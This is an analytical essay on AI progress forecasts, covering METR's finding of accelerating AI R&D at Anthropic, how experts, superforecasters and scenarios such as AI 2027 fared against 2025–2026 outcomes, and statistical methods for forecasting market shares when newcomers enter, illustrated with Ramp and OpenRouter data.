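METR reached a different conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses confidential data from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

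The public part of the case relies on AECI, an index similar to the ECI that also covers unreleased Anthropic models. According to Mowshowitz, results from the unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company's larger Mythos models brought a one-off jump while progress otherwise continued as before. The public models alone could fit that simpler explanation. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

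They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph by model family and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The forecasts for the next year's gain would then be roughly:

- 15 points if there was only a jump
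- 25 points if there was a jump and a slope change of 1.63
- 29 points if the rate nearly doubled and stays there.

METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to about 20 to 46 points, so dprkay's version is well within it. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact multiple.

The cause is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's access is a good reason to take its conclusion seriously, but outsiders can't check its reasons for attributing the faster progress to AI assistance. nostalgebraist's strongest argument against that attribution is that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents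 were too weak to be a plausible cause.

This disagreement matters less than it seems for a one-year forecast of Anthropic's models, because both sides accept that the company's recent rate is about twice the old one and so favour fitting the trend to data from late 2025 onward. Their forecasts diverge over longer periods. If a single change in training explains the acceleration, a straight line at the new rate gives a gain of 58 points after two years. If better AI keeps speeding up research so that the rate doubles every year, the gain is about 42 points after one year and 126 after two. A second doubling of the rate at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would support METR's account.

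## Published AI forecasts scored against outcomes

Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

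Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

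### Benchmark scores and time horizons

The table shows each group's median forecast for FrontierMath and for the time horizon at 80% success instead of the usual 50%.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (asked in mid-2025) | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 (asked in mid-2025) | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
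| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (asked in spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The best FrontierMath score was 19% when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the score would be between 23% and 41% at the end of 2025, and the outcome was at the edge of that range. The later miss was much larger. In September 2026 the score was 94%, already above the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030 (93%).

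Part of the later miss may come from the June 2026 revision of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three tiers that LEAP asked about. A correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key has an error, so a score of 94% may have been impossible on the version the panel was forecasting.

Todd says his FrontierMath forecast of 32% was for the end of 2026, but it was probably for the end of 2025. That would make it about nine points too low, instead of more than 60 points off. LEAP didn't ask about 2026, only 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd also describes himself as more bullish than most, and 32% is above the median expert's forecast only for 2025. The median expert's answers imply about 43% for 2026.

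More recent data did not always lead to a better forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an earlier survey, in which 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right and closer than the median of the LEAP experts who answered months later. The earlier survey eventually listed OpenAI's o3 at 24%, whereas LEAP started from the 19% measured in Epoch's own tests. The respondents also differed. Half of those in the earlier survey expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

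Experts were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, according to Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

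A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and 53% means eight. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one. The forecasts were clearly too low, but only by a few correct answers.

The time-horizon forecasts show most clearly how the panel used old data. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would have taken one doubling every seven months, which is close to METR's doubling time since 2019, although METR calculated it for 50% horizons. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling every four months, which matches METR's trend since 2023.

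METR had published the faster rates in January, so the typical panelist either hadn't seen them or expected growth to slow. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the median expert expected by December had already happened.

### Differences between the groups

These results don't support ranking superforecasters below experts. The two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and superforecasters were slightly closer on the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions they had answered in 2022. The public's forecasts were lower than the experts' in all three rows of the table.

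Company leaders are harder to score because they rarely give forecasts in a form that anyone can check. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts well-known forecasts by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for 2025 as misses. However, the Ledger deliberately logs the loudest predictions, and it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

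Nearly all the forecasts about mathematics were too cautious. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. A year earlier, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. Todd had put the chance at 7%.

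A single event can't prove that 10% was wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Some panelists also gave low answers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so they were partly forecasting when the committee would make an award. The 2054 date is harder to excuse, because it was about 28 years too late if the September result holds.

### Todd's explanation of his errors

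Todd says his early forecasts were too low because growth stayed on the faster trend it had followed since 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether that trend would continue, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older, slower one.

Splitting the difference was more reasonable than it looks now. Suppose a capability was equally likely to be growing threefold or tenfold a year. Between March 2025 and the end of 2026, it would grow about 7-fold on the slow trend and 56-fold on the fast one. A forecast of 20-fold, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, minimises the expected squared error on that scale, but it is certain to be wrong by a factor of almost three. A forecaster in this position should publish both possibilities, or an interval wide enough to include them.

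His other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, when 10% to 20% would have been a better match. Equal ratios work only for low scores, though, because a score of 60% can't double. The formula behind the ECI is a reason to use log odds instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. If capability rises steadily, log odds rise in a straight line. Equal steps in log odds are close to equal ratios when scores are low, and they flatten the forecast as it approaches 100%.

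FrontierMath scores provide a rough test. Murphy and colleagues report best scores of 1.03% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. The table extends a straight line through those two points on each scale.

| Assumption | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains in percentage points | 34% | 50% |
| Equal gains in log odds | 77% | 98% |
| Outcome | 41% | 94% |

The percentage-point line was more accurate over eight months, and the log-odds line was far more accurate over 17. The log-odds line is sensitive to its starting point, because a score of 1% on a few hundred problems is only about three correct answers. If the first score had been twice as high, the forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 65% instead of 77%. The 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overshot by about that much, with a median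 forecast of 66%. Todd's correction therefore helps most when a forecaster has enough data to estimate the slope, or a long enough horizon for the scale to matter more than the starting point.

Todd believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro is evidence against this if he made it in LEAP's survey that November and December.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

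On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had placed third among the 421 people in the earlier survey. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, so like Todd, she moved only part of the way towards the recent trend.

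Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That was already half of the 24 hours she had forecast, with ten months left. In March she wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also used evidence besides the estimate, which had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and that agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

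In November METR published a figure of 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast than to her revision. METR used harder tasks by then, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better. If the new tasks halve a model's estimated horizon, 27 hours corresponds to 54 on the old ones, which is above her original 80th percentile but well short of 100. Her first forecast was probably too low and her revision too high. She seems to have revised too much in response to one very noisy score, as participants did with noisy signals in the urn experiments.

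### AI 2027 and forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite error. It described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027, and included many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measures it had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

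At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. The percentage depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, even on the February data.

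The results varied widely between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 104% as fast as in the authors' intended model, but 66% as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

In the 2025 survey, Kokotajlo also expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. The median forecast of all 421 participants on that benchmark was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, even the median forecast was too high, at 88% against an outcome of 81%.

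Still, if the pace was 65–75%, *AI 2027* came closer on capabilities than most LEAP panelists did. Todd notes that the scenario described its authors' single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median. It is therefore likely to be too early as a central forecast.

### Whether measured horizons describe real work

A forecast can match a benchmark and still mislead people about what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened with time horizons. He estimated horizons from the ECI scores of OpenAI and Google models, then compared them with the companies' published data on how the same models perform on internal tasks. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

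Naam attributes the gap to the choice of test tasks. Evaluators need tasks that a computer can score as a success or failure, which excludes much of the vague and messy work that people do. As another example, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that METR found project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Counting those changes as failures reportedly cut one model's horizon from about 50 minutes to 8.

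Naam also answers critics who object that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The first objection has some merit. For the best models on 1 September 2026, his conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate, implying that the estimate is about 12 minutes. But METR had measured only 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview in May, and in November its longest published horizon was 27 hours at 50% success, an easier standard. Much of the gap may therefore come from the conversion. Even so, METR's 3.1 hours is about 15 times OpenAI's estimate.

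Impossible tasks could account for much of what remains. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, because even with 20% of tasks impossible, the model would need to succeed on only 63% of the others.

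Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster than how large it is. If real-work horizons were always one-fifteenth of measured ones, both would double at the same rate, and a forecaster could divide the measured-horizon forecast by 15. Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a lasting difference in growth rates, but data of this kind are a better starting point for forecasting useful work than a converted benchmark trend.

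### Revenue forecasts

Revenue is also evidence of usefulness, and it grew faster than almost everyone expected. The table shows forecasts of annualised revenue.

| Target | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
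| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet known |

About half of the first miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8 times. A smaller group forecast the same total on a Metaculus question that opened in December 2024. Their median was nearly the same, at $15.7 billion, and their 75th percentile was $29.8 billion.

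An outdated starting figure can also make forecasters seem to have underestimated growth when they overestimated it. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in 2024, and Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, but Murphy and colleagues note that a later version of the source study put the 2024 figure at about 4.1%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, use grew by about 40%, while forecasters had expected it to double.

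The AI companies also underestimated their own revenue growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. OpenAI started the year at about $20 billion and Anthropic at about $10 billion, so those plans imply a combined total of roughly $84 billion by December, close to the superforecasters' $90 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the actual total had already reached $105 billion in August.

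*AI 2027* was nearly right about OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its forecast for the largest company nine months later was far too low. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the largest.

Todd's $225 billion forecast may be the exception to this underestimation. He thinks it could prove too high, though it is within his interval. Revenue would have to more than double between August and December to reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first seven or eight months of the year, and at that pace it would end the year between about $200 billion and $260 billion. The forecast therefore depends on 2026's growth rate lasting all year, and a modest slowdown in the autumn would make it wrong.

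### What the record can and cannot test

Many of the misses have the same cause, so the list contains fewer independent errors than entries. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all measure roughly the same models on mathematics and programming. A forecaster who underestimated reasoning models would be too low on all three. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Todd scored five of his own formal forecasts, which would be about as informative as 1.3 independent forecasts if the correlation were 0.7.

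The choice of questions also makes underestimates look worse than overestimates. Survey designers pick benchmarks that models have not yet solved, and the best score to date can't fall. With the best FrontierMath score at 19%, a forecast of 31% could be at most 12 points too high but as much as 69 points too low. Forecasters who were as likely to overestimate the pace of progress as to underestimate it, and by as much, would therefore still appear too cautious on average when scored in percentage points.

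Forecasts about subjects other than the laboratories' own products had more mixed results. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The record also covers a period when AI progress mostly sped up, which favours anyone who gave recent data more weight. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, so the pattern predates the latest acceleration. But no comparable set of scored forecasts covers a long slowdown, when giving recent data more weight would have produced forecasts that were too high.

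Even in this period, recent data were sometimes misleading. In the analysis that mentions the companies' plans, Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to sevenfold per year in July 2025. A forecaster who accepted this slowdown and extended the new rate from the end of 2025 would have predicted about $31 billion for the end of July 2026, but Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion.

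Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who predict AI capabilities well may not do as well on politics, economics and culture, where they have no steady trend to extend. The evidence is a handful of predictions from two scenarios by Kokotajlo, so it is suggestive at best. One of them, about market structure, was *AI 2027*'s prediction that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

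## Forecasting markets whose structure changes

Suppose sellers A, B and C make 60, 30 and 10 of the 100 sales in a market each month. If all three double their sales, total sales have a large level shift, but the shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. Exponential smoothing of the shares gives correct forecasts before and after the change, as does any other weighted average of past shares.

Now suppose the total stays at 100 and a newcomer, D, takes 40 sales a month, leaving A with 30, B with 20 and C with 10. With a decay of 0.8, the old shares still have 51% of the weight after three months.

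| Seller | Old share | New share | Smoothed share after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 40% | 20% |

The forecast is 15 points too high for A and 20 points too low for D. A persistence forecast would have been right for all four sellers after a single month, so giving recent data more weight speeds up the recovery. But it can't help before D's first sale, because D's share is zero in every past observation and any weighted average of zeros is zero. A test for a break would find none in those months either. To allow for D, the forecaster needs information from outside the share history, such as a launch announcement or data on how newcomers fared in similar markets.

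### Models of shares that sum to one

Fitting a separate trend to each share can give impossible results even if nobody enters. If A's share falls from 60% to 45% to 30% in successive months, a straight line reaches −15% three months later. Statisticians avoid this by forecasting log-ratios. With C as the reference seller, the original shares become:

ln(60/10) = 1.79 for A, and ln(30/10) = 1.10 for B

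Log-ratios can take any value, so ordinary forecasting methods work on them. To convert the forecasts back into shares, the forecaster raises e to each one, counts C as 1, and divides each result by the total. These shares are always positive and sum to one.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, however, so D has no log-ratio before its first sale. A common workaround is to replace the zeros with a small number, but then the forecast depends on which number she picks. If she uses 1% and smooths the log-ratios with a decay of 0.8, her forecast for D after three months is 7%. With 0.1% it is 2%, and with 0.01% it is below 1%. Smoothing the plain shares gave 20%, and the true share is 40%. Log-ratios give forecasts that are far too low here because they measure proportional change, and the halfway point between 0.1% and 40% on a logarithmic scale is only 2%.

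Forecasters who also want intervals often use the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a whole set of shares at once. It has a mean share m for each seller and a concentration λ, which sets how tightly the outcomes cluster around those means:

standard deviation of a share = √(m(1 − m)/(λ + 1))

With λ at 100, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points for a seller with a mean share of 40% and 3.0 points for one with 10%. The Dirichlet also handles zeros poorly, because it requires every listed seller to have a mean share above zero. A forecaster can add an "everyone else" category to allow for newcomers as a group, but she still has to decide how large to make it.

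### A Dirichlet model with a gradual break

In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) tested such a model on data about how far ahead customers booked with Airbnb, Katz's employer. Each month's bookings fell into ten categories by the time between booking and the date Airbnb recorded its fee, from less than one month to nine months or more. The data covered four world regions from January 2014 to January 2021, and the pandemic abruptly moved customers towards later bookings in March 2020.

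The basic model forecasts the log-ratios from a trend, the season, their latest values and its own latest errors. Katz then added a break:

log-ratios = usual path + w × Δ × v

Here v sets which categories gain and which lose, Δ is the size of the change, and w is the fraction of the change that has happened so far. In the gradual version, w rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve, and the model estimates the curve's timing and speed. For comparison, Katz fitted a version in which the whole change happens in March 2020 and another with no break. Each model made 28 one-month forecasts, from seven starting dates in each region.

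| Model | Error in log-ratios | Average error per category (points) | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.209 | 2.30 | 53.6% |
| Instant break | 0.932 | 1.88 | 66.1% |
| Gradual break | 0.921 | 1.73 | 79.6% |

Modeling the break as either instant or gradual reduced the error in log-ratios by almost a quarter. The gradual version was barely more accurate than the instant one, and less accurate in the Asia-Pacific region, but its intervals were clearly better. The instant version assumes that every month since March 2020 reflects the same new level, so its intervals don't account for a change that is still under way. The gradual version's intervals are wider because they include uncertainty about how much of the change remains.

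The 28 forecasts provide much less evidence than 28 independent tests would, because all four regions were responding to the same pandemic within the same seven months. Katz also gave both break models the break's start date. An S-curve that only rises suits a change that keeps going in one direction, but in a second test, on how long guests stayed, part of the change later reversed. In that test, the instant version's coverage was slightly closer to 80% (83.0% against 85.7%), and its forecasts were more accurate in the region with the strongest reversal.

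The main limitation for market forecasting is that the ten categories never changed. Every booking before and after the pandemic belonged to one of them, so nothing like seller D could appear.

### Bringing in outside information

When the newcomer is a new generation of an existing product, the older generation's sales contain some relevant information. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, combined the spread of a product among new buyers with the replacement of its predecessor. They started from an earlier model by Bass, in which the fraction of potential buyers who have adopted a product t months after its launch is:

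F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

The parameter p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q how strongly existing users influence them. For two generations, with m₁ as the first one's potential sales and m₂ as the extra sales that only the second can attract, the model is:

old generation = F₁ × m₁ × (1 − F₂)

new generation = F₂ × (m₂ + F₁ × m₁)

Suppose the old generation has reached its potential of 100 sales a month, the new one could add 50, p is 0.05 and q is 0.5. Three months after the launch, F₂ is 28%, so the old generation sells 72 and the new one 41. After six months, F₂ is 70%, so the old generation sells 30 and the new one 106.

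Norton and Bass assume that the coefficients of innovation and imitation, p and q, are the same for every generation, so a forecaster can estimate the speed of adoption from the old product, but not the launch date or m₂, the market potential the new generation adds. The model also doesn't separate existing users who upgrade from new buyers who skip the old generation. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* does. The distinction matters for revenue because new buyers add payments rather than replacing existing ones.

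Buyer-choice models can include a rival before it has sold anything. In the simplest, the logit model, each product has an attractiveness score u based on features such as price and quality:

share = e^u / (sum of e^u for all products)

If e^u is 60, 30 and 10 for A, B and C, and D's price and quality imply 66.7, the model correctly predicts D's 40% share. But it wrongly predicts that every existing seller will lose the same fraction of its share, leaving A with 36%, B with 18% and C with 6%. The true shares are 30%, 20% and 10%, so D evidently competes mostly with A. Forecasters can correct for this by grouping similar products so that a newcomer takes more from its own group, if they know which group it will join.

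If the forecaster doesn't know whether D will enter, she can give each scenario a probability. With a one-in-four chance of entry, A's expected share is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5%. Like Todd's halfway forecasts, this number is sure to be wrong, because A will end up with either 60% or 30%.

A forecaster can estimate the probability from comparable past markets. *Forecasting for Marketing* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1999) includes analogies among the methods it reviews. The choice of comparisons can bias the estimate, because people remember the newcomers that succeeded. A fair comparison counts every company that entered at a similar stage, including those that stayed small.

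### Why better explanations don't always forecast better

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to distrust relations fitted to past behaviour. People act partly in response to the rules and incentives they face, so a fitted relation describes how they acted under the old rules. If the rules change, people act differently, and the relation may no longer hold, however much data the forecaster used to estimate it.

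Suppose a company pays a flat monthly fee for AI. Its staff have no reason to care about the price per token, so a statistical model fitted to their usage would show no effect of price. If the company switches to paying per token and makes a cheaper AI model the default, usage starts to depend on price. Something like this may have happened in 2026. The payments company Ramp reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) that some businesses had set company-wide defaults to reduce use of the most advanced models. Those models' share of tokens among Ramp's customers had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August.

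Buyers on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, probably cared about price all along but at first had no cheap model that could do the work. In December 2025 the venture investor Tunguz (2025) observed that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, yet had kept a stable share of about 22–25% of tokens there over the previous year. A forecaster could have wrongly concluded from this that price hardly mattered. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), few laboratories had models good enough for long autonomous tasks in early 2026, and open-weight models then caught up. In the week of 23 November they handled 78% of tokens.

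Lucas's argument favours models of why people buy over models of what they bought. The evidence on whether such models forecast market shares better than simple ones is mixed. Brodie and De Kluyver (1987), in *A comparison of the short term forecasting accuracy*, compared econometric models, which explain shares by variables such as price and advertising, with naive extrapolation. *Predictive accuracy of simple versus complex econometric market share models* (1992) reports that the comparison covered 15 brands in three markets and that naive forecasts often did better. *Conditions When Market Share Models Are Useful for Forecasting* (1994) contrasts this with a 1990 study by Kumar and Heath, in which causal models consistently beat the naive one on aggregated weekly data.

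An explanatory model can forecast less accurately than a naive one, partly because it requires predictions of what competitors will do. If next month's share depends on four companies' prices, the forecaster has to predict those prices first, and any errors carry over into the share forecast. *Comparing naive with econometric market share models when competitors’ actions are forecast* (1994) points out that an earlier criterion for choosing between the two kinds of model did not account for this.

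Another reason is bias from converting log-ratios back into shares. Suppose a seller's log odds are equally likely to be one above or one below the value for a 10% share. Its share will be either 23.2% or 3.9%, which averages 13.6%, but a forecaster who converts only the central value gets 10%. Fok proposes simulating many outcomes and averaging the shares, and illustrates the method with five brands of tuna.

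Explanatory models should have more of an advantage when the market is changing. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* reports support for this from earlier literature and from forecasts of American air travel for 1963–1968, though those forecasts cover only one market. Fitting an econometric market-share model requires past data for every brand, so the comparisons between econometric and naive forecasts provide little evidence about new brands.

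### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses

Each month Ramp publishes the percentage of American businesses on its platform that paid each AI company, one of the longest public records of competition between these companies. The table starts in July 2025, just after Ramp (2025) changed its method. Later figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Business AI adoption flatlines* and *Anthropic's breakout month*, and for March and April from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Some values were calculated by subtracting the reported change from the next month's level.

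| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| September 2025 | 35.5% | 12.2% |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| November 2025 | 34.8% | 15.1% |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

These figures allow a small backtest of one-month forecasts, because five of the months (October, November, December, January and April) have a value for the month before. The next table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

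| One-month forecast | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier months | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Latest value (persistence) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Latest value plus average monthly gain so far | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For OpenAI, whose percentage hardly moved until April, the long-run average was slightly more accurate than persistence. For Anthropic, the long-run average had almost three times the error of persistence, and adding the average gain to the persistence forecast halved its error. Five forecasts are too few to establish much, and the differences for OpenAI are negligible, but the best weighting clearly differed between two companies in the same market over the same months.

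None of these methods would have predicted the change of leader. Between July and October 2025, OpenAI's lead shrank from 24.0 points to 21.5. At that pace Anthropic would have caught up in December 2027. Adding data up to January 2026 would have moved the date to February 2027, but Anthropic was ahead by April 2026.

Spending by new customers gave an earlier signal. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), also using Ramp's data, looked at companies buying AI tools for the first time. OpenAI received 60% of these companies' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and half by early January. By mid-March, Anthropic was receiving more than 73% of all spending by first-time buyers. New customers are a small part of the total in any month, so their choices can reverse well before the overall ranking does.

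A new product seems to have driven much of the change. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) credits Anthropic's coding tool, which became very popular early in 2026. Anthropic gained 14.9 points between January and April while OpenAI lost only 3.6, so most of the gain can't have come from businesses leaving OpenAI. In January, Ramp found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI and that the two companies lost customers at nearly the same rate, about 4% a month.

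Businesses can pay both companies, so these percentages don't sum to 100%, and a Dirichlet or log-ratio model would be wrong for them. A forecaster could first divide the businesses into groups that don't overlap. In January, about 16% paid both companies, 20% paid only OpenAI, 3.5% paid only Anthropic and the rest paid neither.

A forecaster who learned from the spring to trust the newest trend would then have made the opposite mistake. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that Anthropic's percentage rose by 2.5 points to 41% in May. Adding five points a month to that, the average gain from January to April, would have given 66% for October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports 44.8% for Anthropic in October and 40.6% for OpenAI.

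Ramp also changed its method in May. A rise of 2.5 points to 41% that month implies 38.5% for April, but Ramp had originally published 34.4%. Anyone who joined the old and new series would have seen a 6.6-point jump in one month, mostly due to the new method.

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggests that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, could be the next Anthropic. In October 6.3% of businesses paid it, up 2.2 points in a month. Anthropic rose from 7% in March 2025 to 34.4% thirteen months later, so the same path would take SpaceXAI to about a third of businesses by late 2027. But Google was at a similar level in January 2026, 4.5%, and had not grown that month. Grok's own percentage took fourteen months to rise from 1.5% to about 4.1%. With so few comparable companies, a forecaster should treat Anthropic's path as one scenario and give at least as much weight to slower growth.

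### Newcomers on OpenRouter

Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) compares developers' shares of tokens in two four-week periods about a year apart, the second ending in April 2026.

| Developer | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 37.0% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| Meta | 5.6% | 0% |
| Qwen | 2.2% | 12.7% |
| Xiaomi | 0% | 13.0% |
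| MiniMax | 0% | 9.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.0% |
| StepFun | 0% | 4.8% |

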